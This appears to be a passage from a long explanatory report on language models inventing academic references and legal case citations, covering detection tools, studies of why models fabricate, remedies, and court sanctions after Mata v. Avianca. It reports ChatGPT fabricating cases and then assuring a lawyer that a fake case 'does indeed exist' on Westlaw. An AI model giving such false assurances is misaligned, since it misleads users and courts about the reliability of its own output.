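RefChecker caught the most problems of any tool tested, but it also flagged half the sound references. These false alarms matter more in ordinary use, where bad references are much rarer than in the test, in which they made up almost a third of the total. At the arXiv rate of 0.39 per cent, 1,000 references would contain about four fakes. A tool with RefChecker's error rates would probably catch all four, but it would also flag about 500 real references. Authors could reasonably check such a list for their own paper, but a conference with hundreds of thousands of citations could not. The test was small, and many of the false alarms came from incomplete databases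 and difficulty extracting references from PDFs, both of which developers can improve.

Chimeric references are harder to catch. The altered Self-Refine citation will pass a check that its identifier works, and it may also pass a loose title search. Comparing the author lists should expose it, but İlter's automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, and he found the rest by reading the entries.

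Preventing invented references is easier than finding them afterwards. Tay describes how academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind prevent them. The program retrieves records of real papers and gives each one a label. The language model cites papers only by these labels, and ordinary code checks that each label belongs to a retrieved record before adding the full reference. The model never writes the author names or the title, so it cannot invent them. Tay ran 100 references from the two tools through a checker, which flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real papers with faulty records.

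This design depends on a clean database, because a fake reference that gets into the index will appear verified. It also does not stop a model from citing a real paper for something the paper does not say. Zhao and colleagues think these content-grounding failures are more common than invented titles, and none of the audits above would count them.

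## Why a model asked for references invents them

Many of the invented references in published papers probably began with an ordinary request to a chatbot. For example, someone asks for a study of whether school gardens get children to eat more vegetables. The model writes a reference the way it writes everything else, one likely token after another.

### One reference, field by field

A model without a search tool has to rely on its parameters. Its training text contained millions of references, so it has learned their form thoroughly: title, authors, journal, year, volume, pages and often a DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for an article. But any one paper, such as a study of school gardens, may have appeared in that text a few dozen times, once or not at all.

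Suppose the model writes the title first. It is likely to begin with "School gardens", since those words are in the question, and to continue with "and children's vegetable intake", since titles in this field often do. If the training text repeated one particular title often enough, that title's next word gets most of the probability at each step, and the model reproduces the title. Otherwise the probability is spread over many words that would fit, and the decoding step picks one. The model runs the same computation in both cases, so an invented title reads as smoothly as a real one.

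The invented title then becomes part of the input for the rest of the reference. The surnames that tend to follow such titles belong to people who work on child nutrition, so the authors may well be real people who never wrote this paper. The journal is probably real too, because each research area has a limited number of journals and their names recur often. The DOI starts with the publisher's real prefix and ends in characters that the model has to guess.

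The fabricated references that researchers have collected fit this account. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had two early versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, including the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023). They looked up all 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. Yet every reference followed APA style, apart from slips such as wrong capital letters, and only 2 per cent of the fabricated articles named a journal that does not exist.

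Invented titles often recombine real ones. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". One real title is identical except that it ends in "for Grid Computing", and another is simply "Access Control in Cloud Computing". Guessed DOIs often lead to real articles, presumably because publishers issue so many similar DOIs. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 33 DOIs GPT-4o had attached to fabricated references, 21 led to real but unrelated articles.

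### Famous papers and obscure ones

If this account is right, models should reproduce much-cited papers more accurately than obscure ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this by having GPT-4.1 generate 100 references across 20 areas of computer science and checking them by hand. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 improved accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Beyond roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the bibliographic record almost word for word.

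In Niimi's test, the title and first author of a reference became reliable first, while the journal and numbers needed far more repetition. This explains corrupted references, in which the model has learned enough to name a real paper but has to guess at the other details and gets some wrong. Walters and Wilder found substantive errors in 43 per cent of GPT-3.5's references to real works and 24 per cent of GPT-4's, most often in the year, volume or page numbers.

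Author lists seem to be the hardest part of a reference to get right when a model has to supply all the names. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references on computer science topics from nine openly available models with no search tool. When asked for 15 references at a time, the models got the authors right in 3 to 13 per cent of cases and the title right in 11 to 40 per cent. This is consistent with Niimi's result if models learn the first name on a paper well before the others. The requested citation style made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence that style does not matter, because the models had to fill in the same five labelled fields for every style.

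A topic's familiarity also matters within a single discipline. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders and checked the 176 references it gave. It fabricated 6 per cent of those on major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28 per cent of those on binge eating disorder and 29 per cent of those on body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied much less. Of the references to real papers, 45 per cent contained an error.

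The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large, but the experiment consisted of only six reviews, one general and one specialised for each disorder. References in the same review are hardly independent, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the result is. The effect of specialisation was also inconsistent. The specialised review had a higher share of fabricated references than the general one for binge eating disorder (46 per cent against 17) but a lower share for body dysmorphic disorder (24 against 32).

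Fabrication rates also vary widely in later medical tests. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* put questions from American orthopaedic guidelines to the chatbot and found that 195 of its 2,736 references (7 per cent) were fabricated. In neurocritical care, a small subspecialty, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27 per cent of GPT's references and 50 per cent of Grok's were fabricated. The two studies used different prompts and models, so the difference in medical field can't explain all of the gap.

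### When a familiar name suppresses the refusal

A model that has not learned of a suitable paper could decline to give one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who study the computations inside models worked out part of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, declines to answer. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each tend to accompany a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced a given word.

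One group of features, active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, pushes the model to apologise for not being able to answer. Features for a well-known person or subject suppress this group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the default features and the model answers "Basketball". The name "Michael Batkin" does not suppress them, so the model apologises. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named sports more or less at random, including chess.

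A model that recognises a person's name may not have learned a particular fact about that person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

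Changing the features changed the model's answers, which is good evidence for this explanation. However, the researchers tested only a handful of prompts in one small model, so it may not account for invented references in general. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, so the traced features are only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues found comparable features for known and unknown entities using a different method, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one technique.

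The tendency to decline by default also comes from post-training, which differs between developers. Without the assistant format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball" instead of declining. The traced cases also all concerned named people, while the request about school gardens names nobody. A familiar topic might suppress the refusal as a familiar name does, which would explain why models readily list papers on almost any subject, but those cases don't show this.

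Chen and colleagues looked for signs in the internal activity of a different model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that a particular field of a reference was wrong. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity that arises while the model processes a finished reference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained for, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. Accuracy improved when the team suppressed a small set of neurons it had linked to the errors, but not when it suppressed random neurons.

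Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field of a reference separately, so there is no single internal signal for an invented reference. They may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that surnames and title words are represented so differently that a probe trained on one fails on the other, even if some shared signal exists. Either way, the model's internal activity contains usable information about whether a field is wrong, and the model writes the field anyway. Training that rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe, would not discourage this.

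### How the request changes the result

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), one of the largest audits of references written by models, covers 69,557 references from ten commercial models on topics in engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI. None of the models used a search tool. The share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

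Those headline rates are too high. Naser's program scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. More than half of the rejected references scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had a search-enabled model check 75 of these, 71 turned out to be real. If the near matches count as real, the range falls to 9.3 to 23.8 per cent. But the totals include tasks in which the model only had to choose from a list of real papers, so models working from memory alone probably invent references more often than the adjusted rates suggest.

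Newer models were not always better. On the looser count, OpenAI's rate fell from 16.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3 for GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 19.2 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 22.8 for Haiku 4.5. All these models are now at least a generation old.

Every model invented a larger share of its references when asked for recent work. On the strict count, 74.1 per cent of references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent advances, compared with 55.0 per cent when it asked for the most important papers. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, and some appeared after the model's training data ended.

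Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found the same effect with a stricter demand. They gave four models 144 questions and asked for a paragraph with references, first without conditions and then with various constraints. The checking program accepted a reference only if it closely matched a database record, so these shares are low estimates:

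| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references, no conditions | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Five references from a set range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight references, arranged as a survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |

The models were told to give references from a range of years that ended in 2025 and typically covered about five years. No more than 2.6 per cent of the references fell outside the range, but the models gave papers with the right dates that nobody could find. A model can easily give a year in the range without knowing a real paper from that year, so the condition mostly stopped the models from using the older, well-known papers they had learned properly.

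A smaller experiment in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) had a similar result. It used 36 academic-style documents generated with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and those with stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. With only nine documents per system, this evidence is suggestive at best. More demanding requests also do not always lead to worse references. In the survey row of the table, Claude Sonnet did better with eight references than with five, perhaps because surveys call for the standard works in a field.

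Naser concludes more broadly that prompts induce invented references and that models have no intrinsic tendency to produce them. The main evidence is a control condition in which the models were asked to explain topics and explicitly told not to cite anything. They produced no references in 3,030 answers. This shows that the models can follow an instruction, but not how often they would invent references if the prompt didn't mention citations.

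### Asking who wrote the paper

Agrawal and colleagues devised a way to detect invented references without looking anything up. To test it, they asked each model for 1,000 titles, five on each of 200 computer science topics, and used an exact web search to label each title as real or invented. GPT-4 had invented 46.8 per cent of its titles, and the older GPT-3 73.6 per cent. The team then tried to recover these labels by questioning the model that had produced the titles.

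The team asked the model ten times, in several wordings, whether the paper existed and counted the yes answers. They also asked, in three separate sessions, who wrote the paper, then had the model compare the answers and estimate how much the author lists overlapped. When asked who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. Two lists with no name in common suggest that the title is invented, even if the model answers that the paper exists.

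The test works because of how the model's probabilities are distributed. Suppose that the model gives author list *i* a probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. Two independent answers then agree with probability

Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>.

For a real paper the model has learned well, one author list might have a probability of 0.9, so two answers agree at least 81 per cent of the time. For an invented paper, the model might give 20 lists equal probability, and two answers then agree only 5 per cent of the time. A yes-or-no question is less informative, because a model that tends to say yes will do so consistently. Agrawal and colleagues compare the method to interviewing witnesses separately and asking each to describe what the suspect was holding.

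With GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title scored higher on the authorship question than a randomly chosen invented one about 88 per cent of the time. Asking directly whether the paper existed did about as well (89 per cent). With ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the authorship question worked clearly better. Combining the two kinds of question gave the best results for every model, but no method worked well on the smallest Llama 2.

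The test fails when an invented title closely resembles a famous real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers agreed because they all referred to the real book. The test also wrongly rejects a real paper when the model has learned its title but not its authors. This is most likely with obscure papers, which a researcher is also least likely to recognise unaided.

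Naser's audit applies a cruder version of the same check to whole lists of references. The models received each request three times. Only 28.6 per cent of the references that appeared in a single run matched a real publication, compared with 88.9 per cent of those that appeared in at least two. Agreement between different models was a better sign that a reference was real, with a match rate of 16.5 per cent for titles that only one model gave and 95.6 per cent for titles that three or more gave. Keeping only the recurring references would therefore remove most fakes, but it would also discard many real, little-known papers and leave mostly widely cited ones.

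### What reduces the errors most

A database search is cheaper and more accurate than questioning the model, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. The obvious remedy is to let the model search before it writes. The best test of this is *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). BibTeX is a plain-text format for references, with a labelled line for each detail. Rao and Callison-Burch switched on web search for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them the title and first author of 931 papers, and asked for the BibTeX entry for each.

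The models got 83.6 per cent of the fields right, but only 50.9 per cent of the entries were right in every field. If errors were spread randomly across fields, only about 23 per cent of entries would have had none, so the errors must cluster in certain papers. The models got 92.7 per cent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 per cent for rarely cited ones and 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the errors were omissions, and the models invented only 1.8 per cent of the values outright.

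Every paper in the test existed and the prompt supplied its title, so these results measure how well search-enabled models describe a paper the user already has in mind, not how often they invent one. The prompt also supplied the first author's name, which was all the main author score required. The DOI is a harder test, since neither the prompt nor the model's memory is likely to contain it for a new paper. The models got it right for 52.2 per cent of the recent papers.

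Search therefore helps, but the model still has to copy what it finds. The models searched for 97.4 per cent of the entries, and Rao and Callison-Burch think the models often found the right paper and then reconstructed its details from memory. That would explain why the models still did best on famous papers. But this is an inference, because the companies' search tools do not show whether a detail came from a web page or from the model.

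Database lookup avoids the copying problem. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a program that fetches a paper's record from library databases, then had the model correct its original entry against that record. The share of error-free entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent of the correct fields became wrong. When GPT-5 and Claude instead had to search, call the lookup program and write the entry in one go, their accuracy improved less and they introduced errors into 4.8 per cent of the correct fields.

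The researchers credit the better result to separating the search from the revision. But part of the gain may have come from how each version got the web address or DOI. In the two-step version, the program took it from the test's own record of the paper, whereas in the one-step version the model had to find it. A user who doesn't have the DOI would probably see a smaller gain.

Having a program copy the reference instead of the model may work better still. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an experiment by Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from deliberately vague descriptions. With web search alone, 28.2 per cent of its entries were perfect. When a program exported the chosen record from the DBLP database, without the model rewriting it, 82.7 per cent were perfect. The search tools that Tay describes use the same principle by letting a model cite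 papers only by label.

The evidence on asking for fewer references is less direct. Chen and colleagues asked models for 5, 10 or 15 references, and accuracy fell as the number rose in nearly every model and field. One version of Qwen3 got 55.2 per cent of titles right when asked for five references and 34.4 per cent when asked for 15. This works out to about 2.8 correct titles in the short list and 5.2 in the long one, so the ten extra references added two or three correct titles and seven or eight wrong ones. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply, as one would expect if the model starts with the papers it has learned best.

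Rao and Callison-Burch cite a benchmark of 13 models in which the hallucination rate had no consistent link to the number of references requested. Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose when it had to give eight references, but the style of the request also changed, so the rise does not show that the number affects accuracy.

The measured gains are set out below. Each row uses its own measure, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

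| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the database record directly | Szeider: perfect entries, compared with web search alone | 28.2% | 82.7% |
| Revise the entry against a database record | Rao and Callison-Burch: entries with every field right, compared with web search alone | 50.9% | 78.3% |
| Keep references that recur in repeated runs | Naser: matches among references that appear once, compared with at least twice | 28.6% | 88.9% |
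| Ask for five references instead of 15 | Chen and colleagues: correct titles from one Qwen3 model | 34.4% | 55.2% |

Asking for fewer references also differs from letting a model stop early, which these experiments mostly did not allow. Naser's prompt told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also to list at least eight. Linardon and colleagues asked for at least 20 references per review. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), another test of GPT-4.1, the required output format did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. There are signs that permission to stop early would help. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate model in Naser's audit, gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts, though it may have been more accurate because it had learned more papers.

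For now, it would be sensible to let the model return a short list of references or none, and to have a lookup program supply the details of each work it names. Dropping the request for references entirely has a drawback. In Davis and Mahmoud's experiment, documents written without citation requirements had fewer fabricated references but more unsupported claims, which are harder for a reader to check.

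## Invented court cases in legal filings and research tools

A legal brief, the written argument a lawyer files with a court, relies on earlier decisions much as a scientific paper relies on its references. A chatbot asked for such decisions can invent them the way it invents papers, by writing plausible names, courts and page numbers. But opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up the cases, and a judge can punish whoever signed the brief.

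### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca over a knee injury. He said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, an international air travel treaty that sets a two-year limit for claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) used their testimony and chat records to reconstruct what they did next.

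Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He first told it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It agreed with him in general statements about the law but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings (the points of law that a court decided) and for more cases. He did not raise the possibility in these prompts that no such case existed, and ChatGPT supplied names, citations and excerpts. Six of the decisions he cited in the brief did not exist.

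The longest-lived of the invented cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", names three real appeals judges, one of whom sits on a different court. Its docket number belongs to another case, and its page reference leads to a third. The opinion starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who was refused a seat on an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Some of the decisions it cites are real but irrelevant, such as *In re Rimstat*, which concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct. Another invented opinion, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as a precedent.

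Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in that court, signed the brief without reading any of the cases and filed it on 1 March. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he filed the excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. It said the same about the other cases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His May affidavit suggested that he asked before filing and that the answers misled him. In his June declaration, he said he asked after the judge had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were invented.

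The answer would have been worthless as evidence at either time, because the model produced it from the same parameters as the fake case. Schwartz had also searched for Varghese elsewhere without finding it, and told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, enclosing a copy of his ruling. He did not require an apology, since a forced one would not be sincere. He faulted them for not checking the AI's output and then defending the cases for weeks after others questioned them, but he did not object to lawyers using AI.

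### The record since then

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of similar cases. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill AI. The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 1,545 on 4 June, so Charlotin added about five cases a day between those dates. Some of the added cases may be older decisions that he found late.

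The database covers legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually fake citations but sometimes other kinds of argument. Its inclusion rule, which beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces, excludes the larger number of fake citations that never come up in a decision, such as those in a brief that a lawyer withdraws before any judge rules on it. The total is a poor guide to how many filings contain invented cases, and it cannot give a rate, because nobody has counted the filings that judges and opponents checked and found sound. Growth in the total could come from more fake citations, more checking or both.

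Charlotin also includes cases in which AI use is only suspected, as eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) notes, and the database marks it as "Implied" in many of them. In one Kansas case from January 2026, the court warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin's reference-checking software then found at least two.

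As with scientific references, a fictitious citation does not prove that whoever filed it used AI, because people can copy one from somebody else's document. In the Mata case, the lawyers defending Schwartz's firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in the first version of their brief. An invented citation can also be hard to tell from a typing error. "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", which ChatGPT placed in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*, shares its name with a real Supreme Court decision in volume 516 of a different series, so a clerk who found only that citation might reasonably take it for a typing error. The evidence of AI use is much stronger when a filing contains several fake cases with invented quotations, or when the lawyer admits it.

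Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026 for the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, a partner acknowledged in a letter to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations and attached a list of corrections (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026). Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner had raised the errors, which included misquotations of the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm reviewed its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI. Schwartz had blamed his mistake partly on poor access to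 federal cases, but a firm this prominent is unlikely to have that problem.

Some courts have since imposed heavier penalties than Castel did. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Another federal judge found fictitious cases and holdings in three filings, barred a California lawyer from the Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). Other courts still impose small fines. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on two, sparing the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility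 (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

### Research tools that search before they answer

Legal publishers offer a different remedy, in which the model searches a legal database before it answers. In early marketing for these tools, LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of the products on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before running the tests, which made it hard to pick questions that the tools would fail.

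Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some from bar examinations. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Ohio, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, for instance that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

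Magesh and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly presents a source as supporting a statement. If a tool is asked whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, answering "Yes" and citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. Giving the same answer but citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, is a hallucination. The same answer with no citation is incomplete rather than hallucinated, as is a refusal to answer. The definition therefore covers content-grounding failures, which checking that the cited case exists would miss.

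Legal experts graded the answers by hand. The last column below leaves out the incomplete ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated at similar rates across all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI had the higher rate when unanswered questions were excluded. It often gives no answer because it searches only practical guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a search tool, but when the two Thomson Reuters products did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

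Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make errors. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to 350 words would raise their hallucination rate from 17 to about 26 per cent. On that rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

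The companies defend their tools mainly by defining hallucination more narrowly. After the tests, LexisNexis said that it promised "not perfection", only that its linked citations were free of hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive had also seemed to use the word only for nonexistent cases and statutes. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this standard, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still count as free of hallucinations. They also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It linked to *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by someone else, probably because the search matched "Luther" and "judge".

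The researchers' argument is stronger, because a lawyer who pays for legal research needs to know what the cases decided, and a working link does not establish that. The narrow promise of working links is still useful, because keeping it would have stopped all six of Schwartz's fake cases.

The choice of product to test was also contentious. The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. A collection of practical guides is arguably a poor substitute for a full case-law database, although the company did market it for general legal research. Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results appeared, and the main tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

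These rates describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and the models behind all such products have improved greatly since. The questions were also deliberately varied, so the rates may not match those in a law firm's daily work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites 17 to 33 per cent as the error rate for such tools. More recent tests, including the legal questions in HalluHard, mostly examine general-purpose models or experimental agents, so they cannot show how much the commercial products have improved.

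### Real cases cited for the wrong law

In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided.

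Errors like this are harder to catch than invented cases, because the reader has to read and understand the decision. Magesh and colleagues found three kinds that are particularly important in law. A tool can get the holding wrong, confuse the authority of different courts, or rely on a decision that a later court has overruled.

Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. According to the tool's answer, when a lender takes over the property securing a fraudulent loan, this counts as returning part of the money. The Court held that only the money from selling the property counts. Suppose a fraudster borrows $300,000 to buy a house, and the bank seizes it when it is worth $200,000 and later sells it for $150,000. The fraudster would still owe $100,000 under the tool's version of the law, but $150,000 under the actual decision.

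Court opinions describe the losing side's arguments and the lower court's ruling before reaching their own conclusion, so a search can easily find a passage that matches the question but states a rule the court rejected. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a trial court had refused to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a particular building, and the appeals court reversed that decision. Westlaw's tool reported the trial court's view as the outcome.

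In the United States, a decision's authority depends on which court made it and where. A ruling from a California appeals court does not bind a federal judge in Ohio, even if the facts match closely. Westlaw's tool wrongly reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a decision of the US Supreme Court. No state court can do that on a question of federal law, and the Nebraska decision did not mention *Millbrook*. A lawyer who believed the answer would have dropped a precedent that was still binding. ChatGPT made a subtler error in the Varghese opinion, which attributes a real Third Circuit decision to the Second Circuit. Second Circuit decisions bind federal judges in New York, so the change made the case look more authoritative than it was.

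In *Arturo D.*, California's Supreme Court allowed police to search a car without a warrant when the driver could not produce identification. The court overturned that rule in *People v. Lopez*, but Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *Lopez* in support. The mistake is understandable, since *Lopez* has to explain the old rule to reject it. A routine check would miss the error because *Lopez* is a real and valid decision that discusses such searches. The reader would have to notice that the court rejects the rule it describes.

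Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, but its AI tool sometimes stated a rule from a flagged case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes the sentence first, then adds citations and leaves out flagged cases. If so, the flagging leaves readers without a source for the statements that most need checking.

### Errors in legal work with many steps

A legal agent can make all these mistakes and others, because it may plan a task, run several searches and read the results before writing advice. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such systems on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law, from examination questions to case analysis. Fifteen combined one of five general models with one of three ways of organising the work, and the other three were purpose-built legal agents.

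The researchers sort errors into 27 classes. Nineteen concern the law or the facts, such as citing Article 1300 of a Civil Code that has only 1,260 articles, or leaving out an exception that decides the case. The other eight concern how the agent works. It may use a statute search to look for court decisions, misread a date of 2018 as 2008, forget what the user asked, or conclude that someone acted intentionally when the facts show only negligence. A judge model checks the whole record of each attempt, including the searches, for each class of error.

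The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro using a method that alternates reasoning with searches, made at least one error in 89.0 per cent of its attempts, and the worst did so in 98.7 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of how often the systems err in ordinary legal work, because the researchers kept a multiple-choice or similar closed question only if six other models had all failed it four times in a row.

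The judge model may also inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound items, and 20 items applied to a task, a faultless attempt would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one flag, assuming the mistakes were independent. The share of applicable error classes that the judge flagged is less sensitive to this problem, and it ranged from 26 to 36 per cent for errors of law and fact. Human experts disagreed with about 13 per cent of the judge's decisions in a sample, so false alarms probably cannot explain all of these flags.

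Reorganising the work changed how often the agents made process errors but had little effect on errors of law and fact. The table gives the share of GPT-5.4's attempts with at least one error of each type.

| Method | Law or facts | Process |
|---|---|---|
| LawThinker: explores, then verifies | 90.0% | 46.2% |
| ReAct: alternates reasoning and tool use | 90.3% | 60.1% |
| Plan-and-Execute: plans first, then carries out the steps | 90.5% | 66.6% |

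LawThinker's separate verification stage may explain its advantage with GPT-5.4. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, however, LawThinker had the highest rate of process errors of the three methods, at 93.1 per cent. A weak model may make further mistakes while checking.

On questions with a definite answer, an average of 68 per cent of attempts that reached the correct answer still contained an error of law or fact, and 37 per cent contained a process error. These rates depend on the same judge model, so they may also be too high. If they are even roughly right, grading only the final answer will miss most of the faults that a lawyer would have to correct before using the work.

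Some errors also tend to occur together. Zhou and colleagues measure this with "lift", the rate at which two errors *s* and *t* appear in the same attempt, divided by the rate expected if they were unrelated:

lift(*s*, *t*) = *P*(*s* and *t*) / (*P*(*s*) × *P*(*t*)).

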